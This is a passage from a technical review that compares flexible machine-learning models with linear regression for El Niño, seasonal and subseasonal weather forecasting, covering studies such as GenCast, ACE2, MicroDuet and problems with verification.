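2. Accept the change only if it also reduces the error on the observations.
3. Stop after 20 rejections in a row.

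The observations determine only whether to accept a change, never its direction, which makes it hard for the network to fit chance features of the short record. The method is close to early stopping, with real data as the validation set. It borrows from Bayesian methods but does not calculate a probability distribution for the weights.

Chen and colleagues used observations from 1983–1999 to check the training and tested the forecasts on 2001–2020, then swapped the two periods. They forecast the Niño3 index, and counted a forecast as useful while its correlation was above 0.5:

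| Forecast | Useful range |
|---|---|
| Persistence | 5 months |
| The small model itself | about 6 months |
| Network trained only on the simulation | 7.5 months |
| Network checked against separate simulated data | less than 8.5 months |
| Network checked against observations | 9.5 months |

A network trained directly on the observations did very poorly. Adding the observations to the simulated training data hardly helped, because the simulated cases greatly outnumbered them.

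The check against observations therefore extended the useful range by about two months compared with training on the simulation alone. With the same check but only past temperatures as input, the range was 7.5 months. Adding heat content made almost no difference, probably because the temperature history already contained that information, but adding both heat content and the past eight days of winds extended the range by two months, to 9.5. The range also depended on the quality of the prior. When Chen and colleagues randomly altered the small model's coefficients, it fell to 5 months without the check and 7 with it.

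The small model is nonlinear only in the size of its noise, so the best forecast of the average outcome is linear, as with the state-dependent noise model described earlier. With enough simulated data, a network trained to minimise squared error would learn nearly the same rule as a linear regression. Chen and colleagues did not include such a regression, so their results support using a prior more than they support using a neural network.

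### A linear model trained on the same simulations

If a network trained on simulations beats a regression trained on observations, either the simulated data or the network's flexibility could be responsible. Finding out which requires a linear model trained on the same simulations. Schloer and colleagues made this comparison within one climate simulation, where networks beat the linear inverse model (LIM) only with more than 500 years of data. *Long-Range Distillation* compares the two kinds of model on real weather, but only four weeks ahead.

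Its simulations came from DLESyM, a machine-learning model of the atmosphere and ocean trained on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. The researchers ran DLESyM 200 times for 90 years each. After removing the runs that became unstable and setting some aside for validation, they had about 11,000 years for training, far more than the few decades of reanalysis.

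One study trained a diffusion network to forecast weekly average weather four weeks ahead in a single step. In tests on other simulated years, training on 11,000 years of simulated data instead of 40 reduced the error of its temperature forecasts by 14%. Much of the improvement came from the variety of the training data. A network trained on 40 years drawn at random from the full set had a lower validation error than one trained on 100 consecutive years, probably because consecutive years repeat many of the same slowly changing ocean conditions.

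For real forecasts, they fine-tuned the network on reanalysis for 1980–2016. They kept most of its weights fixed and made the training steps ten times smaller, which limited how much fine-tuning could change what the network had learned from the simulation.

The linear version was a LIM for air temperature. It mixed the two sources by choosing the matrix G that minimises

(average squared error on reanalysis) + λ × (sum of squared differences between G and the simulated matrix)

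This is ridge regression, except that it shrinks the coefficients towards their simulated values instead of towards zero. For a temperature pattern with variance c, the weight on the reanalysis is about c/(c + λ). In the best mixture, this weight was 31% for a pattern of average variance. By the same formula, it would be 82% for a pattern with ten times the average variance and 4% for one with a tenth of it. The model therefore relied mostly on the reanalysis for high-variance patterns and on the simulation for low-variance ones, which are hard to estimate from the short record.

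With simulated data, the best LIM used 350 patterns instead of 50, which raised the number of coefficients from 2,500 to 122,500.

In tests on 2018–2022, simulated data improved both the LIM and the diffusion network, and the mixed LIM beat the network. The mixed LIM was slightly but significantly better than ECMWF's dynamical forecasts over North America and Eurasia, and worse over Central Africa and the tropical oceans. All the models were at best modestly better than climatology.

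This is good evidence that a linear model can benefit just as directly from simulated data, but it doesn't show that linear models are always better. The LIM forecast only temperature, while the network had to produce the whole state of the atmosphere. The researchers suggest that the network's training target may have put it at a disadvantage. Four weeks is also a short lead, and nonlinear effects in the ocean may need longer to matter. The researchers trained a network for forecasts 12 weeks ahead, but tested it only inside the simulation, where it was slightly better than climatology.

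### Running a weather model for a whole season

A weather model can learn from far more cases than a seasonal model can. Forty years of reanalysis contain about 29,000 twelve-hour steps, and the weather changes so quickly that many of these steps are nearly independent. If a model learns correctly how the atmosphere responds to a warm ocean from one step to the next, it might get the seasonal average right without training on seasonal averages.

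This avoids the biases of physical climate models, but Palma and colleagues point out that it doesn't solve the limited sampling of slow changes. Forty years of reanalysis contain only about ten El Niño events. Small errors can also build up. An error of 0.005°C per step would grow to 1.2°C over the 240 steps of a four-month forecast if nothing counteracted it.

Kent and colleagues (2025) tested ACE2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the 23 northern winters from 1993/94 to 2015/16. According to the Met Office's *machine learning model demonstrates promising seasonal forecasting capability*, ACE2's forecasts of the winter North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) had a correlation of just under 0.5 with observations, within the range of 0.3 to 0.6 typical of physical models. Globally, it performed worse than the Met Office's own physical model. It also forecast the winter of 2009/10 poorly,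 when the NAO reached a record low and the United Kingdom had one of its coldest winters since 1884. Adam Scaife, a co-author, attributes this to the difficulty of forecasting conditions outside the training data.

Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2025), in *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, tried the same with GenCast, which its developers designed for forecasts of up to about two weeks. They started it on 1 November of each year from 2004 to 2024 and ran it to the end of February.

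Neither ACE2 nor GenCast simulates the ocean, so the researchers had to supply its temperature. In the realistic version, they assumed that the anomalies of 1 November would last all winter. Antonio and colleagues also ran GenCast with the sea temperatures that later occurred, which no forecaster could have known. The table shows the average anomaly correlation for December–February, with long-term trends removed:

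| | GenCast, persistent ocean | GenCast, actual ocean | ECMWF's SEAS5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, tropics | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Temperature, northern extratropics | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Temperature, southern extratropics | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Pressure, tropics | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Pressure, northern extratropics | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With a persistent ocean, GenCast was clearly worse than SEAS5 in the tropics and about as good in the northern extratropics. Running it with the actual ocean made its temperature forecasts much better, partly because air over the sea is about as warm as the water below. This did not improve its pressure forecasts for the northern extratropics.

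GenCast also produced broadly the right rainfall patterns for the strong La Niña of 2010–11 and the strong El Niño of 2015–16. However, its forecasts with a persistent ocean were overconfident, as expected when every run assumes the same future sea temperatures. With the actual ocean, its temperature probabilities were well calibrated.

GenCast's forecasts of the NAO had a correlation of 0.37 with the observations, compared with 0.25 for SEAS5. With 21 winters, a correlation needs to be about 0.37 to differ significantly from zero in the one-sided test that Antonio and colleagues used, so GenCast's result was barely significant. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance. GenCast's training data also ran to 2018, so it covered most of the test winters. Antonio and colleagues argue that the test is still fair because a four-month run takes the model into states that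 were not in its training data. This is reasonable, but only the winters from 2019 onwards fall completely outside the training period.

*A robust empirical seasonal prediction of winter NAO and surface climate* (Wang, Ting and Kushner, 2017) provides a linear benchmark for the NAO. It used a multiple regression on autumn sea ice, sea temperature and stratospheric winds, and reported more skill than the dynamical models of the time. Most of that skill came from sea ice, which GenCast does not receive. Running the regression on the same winters as ACE2 and GenCast, with only the data available on 1 November, would show whether the weather models add any skill beyond what a few good predictors provide.

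The assumption that ocean conditions persist works fairly well from November to February, because ENSO usually peaks then and changes slowly. It would work much worse across the spring barrier, and it cannot predict the onset of El Niño, which requires a weather model coupled to an ocean that responds to the atmosphere. Christensen (2026) describes early 70-year simulations in which ACE2 was coupled to a physical ocean model, but how machine-learned atmosphere models behave when coupled to an ocean model remains largely unexplored.

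### Models that have learned from other data

Some developers pretrain a network on millions of small artificial tables, each with a different made-up rule linking the predictors to the outcome. The network can then forecast a new case from a table of past cases without further training. Others pretrain on large collections of time series, such as sales or electricity demand.

A model of this kind could help with 40 seasons of data because it has learned which relations are common, for example that most are smooth and that only a few predictors usually matter. Much like a regularisation penalty, this can reduce variance. But sales figures and artificial tables contain no information about the Pacific, so they cannot replace missing examples of very strong El Niños. Tests on ENSO would also need care, because Niño3.4 is freely available and the model might have seen the test years during pretraining.

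Pretraining can also use climate data without training on the outcomes to be forecast. Panahi and Bracco trained a network to compress 13 monthly maps of the ocean and atmosphere into 32 numbers and reconstruct the maps from them. Each month provides thousands of values to learn from, and the network cannot overfit a forecast target it isn't trained on. They then used three damped oscillators based on the 32 numbers to predict a correction to their four-predictor regression. As described earlier, the correction raised the regression's score, but not to XRO's level.

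A summary learned in this way may lose information a forecaster needs. Omitting a small temperature change adds little to the reconstruction error, so training does little to preserve it, even if the change matters a lot for next winter.

### The test record is still short

Ten thousand simulated years do not increase the number of real winters available for testing. Ham and colleagues had 34 years for testing, so a correlation of 0.5 had a standard error of at least 0.13. The five test years of *Long-Range Distillation* contain many weekly forecasts but very few different ENSO conditions.

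Researchers can at least keep the test years out of training. *Using Deep Learning to Identify Initial Error Sensitivity for Interpretable ENSO Forecasts* (2024) trained a network on 16,500 simulated years and no reanalysis. The network helps choose simulated states that resemble the present, and the way those states developed provides the forecast. In the test on real data, the researchers calculated each anomaly relative to the previous 30 years only, following Risbey and colleagues. These choices avoid the main leaks but don't make the test longer.

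Simulations can also provide thousands of extra test years, but these show only how well a model forecasts the simulation. Palma and colleagues trained networks with and without pretraining on real observations for 1948–2007, then compared their output with observations for 2008–2022. In both cases, the network's skewness map had a correlation of 0.72 with the observed map. The observed maps for the two periods also had a correlation of 0.72 with each other, so the real data could not show which network was better.

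## Do flexible models forecast seasonal rainfall and temperature better than regression?

Most people who use seasonal forecasts want to know about rainfall or temperature where they live. Both are less predictable than El Niño, so a flexible model has less signal to learn and more noise to fit by mistake.

### Why these targets are harder

Suppose a forecaster has three predictors, and a fifth of what they can predict is nonlinear. Adding their three squares and three pairwise products to a regression would capture that part, but the record has to be long enough to estimate six more coefficients. The earlier formula for the cost of extra coefficients gives the break-even point:

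| Target | Predictable share of variance | Nonlinear part | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niño3.4 a few months ahead | 70% | 14% | 23 |
| Regional rainfall | 10% | 2% | 280 |

The percentages are only illustrative, but they show that the same kind of nonlinearity can be worth modelling for El Niño yet require too much data to model for rainfall, where collecting 280 cases of one season would take 280 years.

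The relations also change with place and time of year. *An interpretable machine learning model for seasonal precipitation forecasting* (Pinheiro and Ouarda, 2025) describes three sources of rain in Ceará, a state in Brazil's Nordeste. Cyclones high in the atmosphere bring much of the early rain. The main rains, from March to May, depend on the temperature difference between the northern and southern tropical Atlantic, which shifts the tropical rain belt. Later rain comes from disturbances that form over western Africa. A forecaster therefore can't simply add data from other regions or seasons to lengthen the record.

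Rainfall also has a strong seasonal cycle, which can make a poor model look good. *RainCheck* (2026) tested models on monthly rainfall in Bangladesh. A baseline that used only how often each station had been wet in that calendar month identified high-rainfall months in later years with 88.4% accuracy. None of the models, including ridge regression and boosted trees, forecast monthly totals in later years better than climatology. Results looked better when the researchers split the data at random, but this caused the kind of leakage described earlier.

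Some researchers rule out flexible models without testing them. *Prediction and Predictability of the Wet-Season Rainfall over Southeast India* (2026) uses ridge regression because its authors judged, reasonably, that 84 years of data were too few for machine learning.

### Seasonal forecasts: three comparisons

In *Forecasting North America Winter Surface Air Temperature Using Machine Learning Methods*, Qian, Jia and Lin (2020) report one of the clearer successes for flexible models. They compared linear regression with two flexible methods for forecasting December–February temperatures: support vector regression (a kernel method) and boosted trees (a series of small trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before). They forecast each winter using models fitted to the other winters. Both flexible models generally did better than the regression, though the conference abstract doesn't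 give the margin.

The regression's accuracy depended less on the number of training winters than the flexible models' accuracy did, as overfitting theory predicts. All three statistical models beat two Canadian dynamical models over central North America. In a separate test on only seven winters, 2011–2017, the flexible models also beat the dynamical models over northern and central North America, but that sample is very small.

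Pinheiro and Ouarda built TelNet, a small neural network that forecasts Ceará's rainfall from recent seasonal rainfall and climate indices. They trained it on 51 years drawn at random from 1941–2001, used the other ten to decide when to stop training, and tested it on years drawn from 2003–2023. They repeated this 1,000 times to see how much the results depended on the choice of years.

In February forecasts of the main rains, TelNet had a lower typical error than ClimaX, a general network for weather and climate, and four of the five dynamical models. Its error was up to 17% larger than that of the fifth, ECMWF's SEAS5, but its probability score was at most 4% worse. In November forecasts of February–April rainfall, TelNet performed better than all the other models. Most dynamical models did better in the dry season.

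The uncertainty ranges were wide, and the test period had only three wet rainy seasons, compared with seven dry ones. However, Pinheiro and Ouarda corrected the dynamical models using all available years except the one being forecast. Risbey and colleagues consider this kind of correction unfair, so it probably favoured those models over TelNet.

TelNet is good evidence that a small network can compete with dynamical models in a very predictable region. But Pinheiro and Ouarda did not compare it with a linear regression, so their results provide little evidence about whether nonlinearity helps. On average, TelNet gave the most weight to the Atlantic temperature difference, followed by an El Niño index, and a regression could use both.

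Sun, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Small Data for Big Tasks in Seasonal Weather Forecasting*, take a middle course with a method called NARMAX. In its common polynomial form, the forecast is a weighted sum of past values, other predictors, and their powers and products, from which a search keeps only a few terms. A result might be

forecast = 0.5 × (last season's value) − 0.2 × (last season's value) × (sea temperature)

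NARMAX produces an equation that the forecaster can read and check for physical sense. Sun and colleagues report that it was at least as accurate as other machine-learning methods when data were scarce. Their tests included an index of high pressure over Greenland. Their abstract gives no figures and mentions no linear benchmark. With ten predictors, NARMAX has 65 possible terms to search, counting the predictors, their squares and their pairwise products, and some will fit a short record by chance.

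### Forecasts two to six weeks ahead

Subseasonal forecasts, which cover roughly two to six weeks ahead, give researchers many more cases because a new forecast starts every week or every day. If flexible models fail on seasonal data only because there are too few cases, they should do better on subseasonal data.

In Senegal, regression forecast rainfall more accurately than flexible models did. Faye, de Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of machine learning-based approaches to improve sub-seasonal to seasonal forecasting*, compared six methods on weekly rainfall from June to September, 1982–2019. Ridge regression was the most accurate up to five weeks ahead, followed by ordinary linear regression. Both beat a random forest, a support vector machine, boosted trees and a neural network. The researchers gave all six methods the same predictors and tuned their settings by grid search.

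The ranking of the models is more believable than their level of skill. Ridge regression's correlation with observed rainfall was 0.56 one week ahead and 0.53 five weeks ahead, a surprisingly small decline. Each predictor summarised a map of winds, cloud, pressure or sea temperature, using the points whose correlation with the rainfall was statistically significant. Faye and colleagues appear to have made these maps from all 38 years, including the year being forecast, which may have inflated the measured skill.

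DelSole's estimate of 505 independent series in maps of seven atmospheric variables gives an idea of how much this could matter. If none of the 505 were related to the rainfall, about 25 would still pass the significance test. Weighting these by their covariance with about 650 weeks of rainfall would create a correlation of about 0.47. As in DelSole's monsoon example, leaving out a year when fitting the regression would not remove this correlation. The leak affects all six methods, but it may help the regressions most, since the predictors are weighted sums fitted to the rainfall.

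### Better predictors in the western United States

*Improving Subseasonal Forecasting in the Western U.S. with Machine Learning* (Hwang, Orenstein and colleagues, 2018) presents two models developed for a year-long US government forecasting contest. Although the paper calls them machine learning, both are linear regressions fitted separately at each of 514 locations.

The first method starts with 20 to 23 candidate predictors, such as pressure, sea temperature and dynamical forecasts. It repeatedly drops the predictor whose removal hurts accuracy least, testing each choice on years left out of the fit. The second method uses only past values of the quantity being forecast. It searches for earlier dates that followed similar weather and uses what happened on those dates as predictors. Although this search is nonlinear, the forecast is still a weighted sum of the predictors.

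The table shows how closely each forecast map of anomalies matched the observed one over the 26 forecasts of the contest year, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern:

| Forecast | Temperature, weeks 3–4 | Temperature, weeks 5–6 | Rainfall, weeks 3–4 | Rainfall, weeks 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped persistence | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| US dynamical model, bias-corrected | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
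| Regression on selected predictors | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Regression on similar dates | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Average of the two regressions | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The organisers' damped persistence forecast was also a regression, based on the previous two weeks. It had negative skill for rainfall, while regressions with better predictors had some skill. The difference between a weak linear model and a good one can therefore be larger than any improvement a flexible model is likely to bring.

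The contest covered only one year, and results varied greatly between years. For temperature at weeks 3–4, the dynamical model scored 0.46 in 2011, better than either regression. In 2017, a version that Hwang and colleagues reconstructed scored only 0.07. Over 2011–2017, averaging the two regressions' forecasts gave a score of 0.32, compared with 0.26 for the dynamical model. Adding the dynamical model's forecasts to the average raised the score to 0.36.

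### Simple corrections against deep networks

Beating climatology does not show that a model needs to be flexible. *Sub-Seasonal Climate Forecasting via Machine Learning* (He and colleagues, 2020) found that boosted trees and deep networks could beat climatology if given carefully built predictors, according to *Beyond Ensemble Averages* (Orlova, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Orlova, Liu and colleagues add that a later study by He and colleagues improved such models significantly by using the average of several dynamical forecasts as a predictor.

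Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues (2021), in *SubseasonalClimateUSA*, compared a wider range of models at 862 US locations, with a forecast every Wednesday from 2011 to 2020. Three of them were simple corrections of standard forecasts:

- Climatology++ averages past values from dates near the target date, and chooses how many years and days to include from recent performance.
- CFSv2++ removes the average error of the US dynamical model, CFSv2, and combines several of its recent forecasts.
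- Persistence++ is a least-squares regression at each location on climatology, recent observations and the CFSv2 forecast.

The table converts their results for weeks 3–4 into the change in typical error relative to plain climatology, so negative numbers are better:

| Model | Temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| CFSv2 with standard bias correction | +0.1% | +8.4% |
| Climatology++ | −1.9% | −1.2% |
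| CFSv2++ | −5.8% | −0.6% |
| Persistence++ | −5.9% | −0.9% |
| Hwang and colleagues' regression on selected predictors | −2.3% | +0.7% |
| Boosted trees | +0.9% | +0.5% |
| Salient 2.0 (neural networks) | +7.1% | +5.2% |
| N-BEATS (deep network) | +46.9% | +29.3% |
| Average of the three simple corrections | −6.3% | −1.8% |

For rainfall, nearly all the improvement over the dynamical model, CFSv2, comes from staying close to climatology. Climatology++ has an error 8.9% lower than CFSv2's but only 1.2% lower than climatology's. A new model can therefore be much more accurate than a dynamical forecast while adding almost no information about the coming weeks.

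The simple corrections clearly beat the deep networks, but the networks had several disadvantages. N-BEATS is a general method for forecasting time series, whereas two of the simple corrections start from a dynamical forecast. Salient 2.0 learns from sea temperatures alone. Mouatadid and colleagues may also have known better how to tune the simple models, which several of them had helped to develop. The results show that having more cases is not enough to ensure that deep networks forecast well, but leave open how well a network would do with the same inputs as Persistence++.

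### Correcting a dynamical model

Orlova and colleagues compared linear and flexible ways of correcting CFSv2. They forecast monthly averages for the United States two weeks ahead, using the model's 24 separate forecasts, past weather and sea temperatures. They trained on 249 months from 1985–2005 and chose settings on data up to 2010. They did not look at the test period, 2011–2020, until they had finished everything else, which makes the results more trustworthy than most. For rainfall, the mean squared errors were:

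| Forecast | Mean squared error (mm²) |
|---|---|
| Climatology | 2.33 |
| Average of the 24 dynamical forecasts | 2.19 |
| Linear regression on the 24 forecasts | 2.26 |
| Linear regression on all 41 predictors | 2.71 |
| Convolutional network | 2.18 |
| Random forest | 2.17 |
| Combination of climatology, the average and the smaller regression | 2.15 |
| Combination of the larger regression, network and forest | 2.07 |

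The flexible models easily beat regression, but the regressions seem to have been weak benchmarks. The larger one estimated 41 slopes from 249 months at each location, and Orlova and colleagues describe no penalty on the size of the slopes. By the earlier formula, estimating that many slopes would by itself raise the regression's expected error by 20%. The smaller regression estimated separate weights for 24 very similar forecasts and did worse than simply averaging them.

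The random forest, by contrast, learned from all 3,274 locations together, which gave it about 815,000 combinations of month and location. Because neighbouring locations have similar weather, these amount to far fewer independent cases, but still more than a single location provides. A linear model could also pool data across locations, for example by shrinking each location's coefficients towards the national average.

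The combination that includes the flexible models has an error 4% lower than the combination of simple forecasts. This is a fairer estimate of what the flexible models add, although a small neural network combines the forecasts in both cases. For temperature, the random forest beat the linear regression and the convolutional network, and clearly beat the simple baselines.

### The AI Weather Quest

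In August 2025, ECMWF started the AI Weather Quest, a real-time forecasting contest that avoids many of the problems with hindcasts. Each week, teams forecast global temperature, pressure and rainfall for days 19–25 and 26–32. They give probabilities for five classes that are equally common in the long run, such as the driest fifth of weeks. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, the contest uses the ranked probability score described earlier, expressed as skill relative to climatology, so a forecast that scores zero is no better than climatology.

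Few entries beat climatology by this measure. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the best model from each of the ten leading teams. Averaged over the three variables, five of these models beat climatology at both lead times in September–November 2025, and seven did in December–February.

MicroDuet, which corrects ECMWF's dynamical forecasts, ranked first in both seasons and was significantly better than ECMWF's own forecasts for every variable and lead time. The best purely data-driven model and the best hybrid, which combines dynamical forecasts with past observations in one system, showed few significant gains except for rainfall. These comparisons cover only 26 weeks from one autumn and winter, so we can't tell from them how the models would rank in other years.

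Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, explain how MicroDuet works. One part removes the dynamical model's average error in its probabilities for that place and time of year. The other is a version of Persistence++ for probabilities. For each class boundary at each location, it uses the regression

P = b₀ + b₁C + b₂W₁ + b₃W₂ + b₄D

where P is the forecast probability of falling below the boundary, C is how often this happened in the past 20 years, and D is the dynamical model's probability. W₁ and W₂ equal 1 if two recent weeks fell below the boundary and 0 if they did not. Suppose the dynamical model gives a 50% chance of a week in the driest fifth. The long-term chance is 20%, and the more recent of the two observed weeks was that dry. With made-up coefficients of 0, 0.6, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.3, the corrected probability is 0.12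 + 0.05 + 0 + 0.15 = 32%. The regression has moved an overconfident forecast towards climatology, much like damping the swings of an ordinary forecast.

The final forecast averages the two parts. In tests on 2016–2024, the regression alone significantly outperformed ECMWF's routine correction for every target except pressure at week 4.

MicroDuet also has a neural-network component called PoET, with about 27 million weights, which adjusts ECMWF's forecasts before the simple corrections. Guan and colleagues used results from 2024 to decide where to include it:

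| Variable | Choice for the contest |
|---|---|
| Rainfall | Simple corrections only |
| Temperature | Equal mix of versions with and without the network |
| Pressure | Version with the network |

This is one of the most direct tests of flexibility for these targets, because both versions start from the same ECMWF forecasts and apply the same final corrections. The network seems to have helped with pressure and temperature but not rainfall, though the choice was based on a single year.

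The rainfall entry, which has no neural network, came first at both lead times in the autumn. It scored 0.06–0.07, meaning that its error was only 6–7% smaller than climatology's. That was still two to three times the score of a combination of six forecasting centres' dynamical models. Each centre's own rainfall forecasts did worse than climatology, even after correction.

The same corrections help data-driven forecasts. ECMWF's subseasonal machine-learning model, described in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), had an average score of 0.03 in 2025, and Guan and colleagues' method doubled that score. ECMWF says that more models have beaten climatology as the Quest has continued, and that the first year showed the value of correcting and combining forecasts.

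A seasonal forecaster cannot simply copy this method, because the method benefits from having more cases than a seasonal system provides. With two start dates a week and hindcasts for 20 years, ECMWF's system provides about 2,000 overlapping cases at each location, while a seasonal system might have 40 for a given season. Estimating four slopes from 40 cases would add about 11% to the expected error, which is more than the advantage of MicroDuet's rainfall forecasts over climatology. A seasonal version would need fewer coefficients, a stronger penalty or data shared between neighbouring locations.

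### Where the gains come from

Flexible models have done better for temperature than for rainfall. Qian and colleagues' models beat a regression for winter temperature, Orlova and colleagues' forest beat one for monthly temperature, and PoET seems to have improved weekly temperature and pressure forecasts. For rainfall, linear methods gave the best results in Senegal and in the Quest's first season. This fits the arithmetic at the start of the section, because temperature usually has a stronger predictable signal. However, the studies differ too much in region and lead time to prove that this is the reason.

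Better predictors and corrections usually improve seasonal forecasts more than nonlinearity does. Hwang and colleagues obtained large gains over damped persistence using linear regression, and a correction with only a few coefficients improved ECMWF's forecasts. Dynamical models already include nonlinear physics, so a simple correction to their output doesn't have to learn that physics from a short record.

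Studies also disagree partly because their linear benchmarks differ in quality. Faye and colleagues gave ridge regression a tuned penalty and the same predictors as the flexible models, and it outperformed them. Mouatadid and colleagues' best regression, which used only a few carefully chosen predictors, also outperformed the flexible models. Orlova and colleagues' larger regression had 41 predictors and no reported penalty, and it did much worse than the flexible models. Neither Pinheiro and Ouarda nor the project on western US rainfall that trained its models on climate simulations included a linear benchmark. Qian and colleagues' result is the best evidence here of a flexible model beating regression at a truly seasonal lead, but it would be more convincing if their regression had also included a tuned penalty and a few squared terms.

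## Are flexible models better at turning points?

The comparisons so far mostly average over all months, including many in which little changes. People who use forecasts often care most about the months when conditions turn. A flexible model that is no better on average could still be worth using if it forecasts those months better.

### Why average scores hide turning points

Beron-Vera's record has 920 months and 20 completed El Niños. If the turning point is the three months around each onset, turning points make up 60 of those months. If the squared error in those months is twice as large as in the others, a model that halves it at every onset and changes nothing else lowers the average squared error by only 6%. A test on 20 years of data could easily fail to detect this improvement. A model can also score well on average while missing nearly every onset.

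Least squares adds another problem because, as explained earlier, it favours damped forecasts, with swings only r times as large as the observed ones, where r is the correlation between forecasts and observations. The shortfall is largest at peaks. With r = 0.6, events that reach two standard deviations above average have an average forecast of only 0.6² × 2 = 0.72 standard deviations above average. The rest comes from unpredictable weather. A neural network trained to minimise squared error tends to damp its forecasts just as a regression does.

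This matters for how researchers count successes. Suppose an event is a season more than one standard deviation above average, everything follows a normal distribution, and r = 0.6. A forecaster could issue the damped forecast, or divide it by 0.6 to give it full-sized swings. Over 1,000 seasons, the two would do as follows:

| | Damped forecast | Full-sized forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error relative to climatology | 0.64 | 0.80 |
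| Events that occurred | 159 | 159 |
| Events forecast | 29 | 72 |
| False alarms | 18 | 86 |

The hit rate, the share of events the forecaster predicted, rises from 19% to 46%, but the two forecasts contain the same information. The full-sized version simply raises more alarms, and more than half of them are false. A hit rate therefore means little without the false-alarm ratio, the share of alarms that no event followed.

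Probabilities avoid the choice between the two versions. In this example, a damped forecast of +0.6 standard deviations implies a 31% chance of an event. The Brier score measures such forecasts by the average of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Each user can then decide when to act. If preparing costs 1 and avoids a loss of 4, it makes sense to prepare whenever the chance is above 25%.

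Turning points are also the cases a flexible model has the least chance to learn from. If a tree splits 20 onsets by heat content and then by the state of the Indian Ocean, each of the four groups has only about five onsets.

### A linear model can forecast a reversal

A reversal looks like something only a nonlinear model could predict, but a linear model can do it if it has the right predictor. Let T be the surface temperature anomaly and h the heat content anomaly, and suppose that each season

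new T = 0.8T + 0.5h

new h = 0.8h − 0.3T

Suppose the surface is warm, with T = 1.0, and the heat below has already drained, with h = −1.2. After one season, T is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.20 and h is −0.96 − 0.30 = −1.26. After two, T is 0.16 − 0.63 = −0.47. The forecast has moved from El Niño to the cold side of zero, even though the equations are linear and have no thresholds.

A regression on T alone has a slope of about 0.8, if heat content and temperature are nearly uncorrelated. When the forecaster applies it season by season, it multiplies the anomaly by the same positive number each time, so the sign never changes:

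| Seasons ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and h, starting from h = −1.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.47 | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| T and h, starting from h = +1.2 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| T alone | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

A separate regression for each lead could have a negative slope a year ahead, as ENSO-CLIPER does. But without heat content as a predictor, it would forecast a reversal after every warm event, including the one in the second row, where plenty of stored heat keeps the surface warm.

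The linear model treats the turn from El Niño to La Niña as the mirror image of the turn from La Niña to El Niño, but strong El Niños lose extra heat and end faster. XRO's nonlinear terms seemed to help most with this rapid change, although Zhao and colleagues tested them on the same years they used for fitting. The physical case for adding a few nonlinear terms is therefore strongest for the end of a strong El Niño.

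### Two decades of onset forecasts

Real-time forecasts are a harder test than hindcasts. *Real-time ENSO forecast skill evaluated over the last two decades* (Ehsan, L'Heureux and colleagues, 2024) examined the forecasts in IRI's archive, which begins in 2002. Statistical forecasts issued just before and during the northern spring lost skill much faster than dynamical ones, according to *How good have models been at predicting ENSO in the 21st century?*, a summary on Climate.gov. For forecasts issued in summer and autumn, the two were about equally good.

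The researchers then looked at the seasons in which seven El Niños and seven La Niñas began. They counted a hit if the average forecast reached the event's threshold. For El Niño, the dynamical average was right at least about 60% of the time over the first three seasonal leads, and 30–40% of the time after that. The statistical average did worse. For La Niña, the dynamical average was right 40–60% of the time at the first two leads, but its hit rate soon fell below 20%. The statistical average had no hits at seven of the nine leads, and its successes at the other two were probably luck, according to the Climate.gov summary.

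These figures may understate the skill of the statistical models. The measure counts hits and ignores false alarms, so it penalises damped forecasts, and averaging several models damps them further. In April 2023, the average statistical forecast for the start of that year's El Niño was +0.43°C, which counted as a miss because it was just short of the threshold. Other misses were real failures. Three seasons before the 2009 El Niño began, the average statistical forecast was about a quarter of a degree below normal. With seven events of each kind, a single hit changes the score by 14 percentage points.

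Missing information in the statistical models could also explain much of the gap, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of nonlinearity. Dynamical models contain nonlinear physics, but they also start from the latest subsurface observations. Many of the statistical models used seasonal averages, which are slow to show a recent change, and many left out heat content. Vimont and colleagues' linear inverse model, which includes heat content and seasonality, clearly beat the archived statistical models on forecasts that started between January and April.

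Skill should also depend on the conditions at the start of a forecast. Heat often builds up during La Niña, which gives the linear model described above a large signal to carry forward. In neutral conditions, T and h are both small, so the forecast stays near zero and random weather determines most of the outcome.

The difference between warm and cold starts is harder to explain this way. In one dynamical model's hindcasts for 1901–2010, forecasts started at the peak of El Niño were more accurate in their second year than those started at the peak of La Niña. The turn towards La Niña was also easier to predict than the turn towards El Niño. This may be partly because El Niños tend to be stronger, but it is also consistent with the extra heat loss after a strong event. Real-time forecasts do not yet show the same advantage, and they predicted La Niña onsets less well than El Niño onsets. One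 of the large misses was in 2010, straight after an El Niño.

### The El Niño of 2026

The Pacific went from a weak, fading La Niña at the start of 2026 to a very strong El Niño by the autumn. This is a rare real-time test of how models handle a large turn.

Ludescher, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Climate network and complexity based ENSO forecast for 2026*, used two unusual statistical methods with data up to December 2025. The first links 14 points in the central and eastern equatorial Pacific to 193 points elsewhere and measures how strongly their daily air temperatures vary together. The average strength of these links tends to rise in the year before an El Niño. The method raises an alarm if this average crosses a threshold of about 2.82 while the Pacific is not already in El Niño. The rule is nonlinear, but its only fitted number is the threshold, which the researchers set using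 data from 1950–1980.

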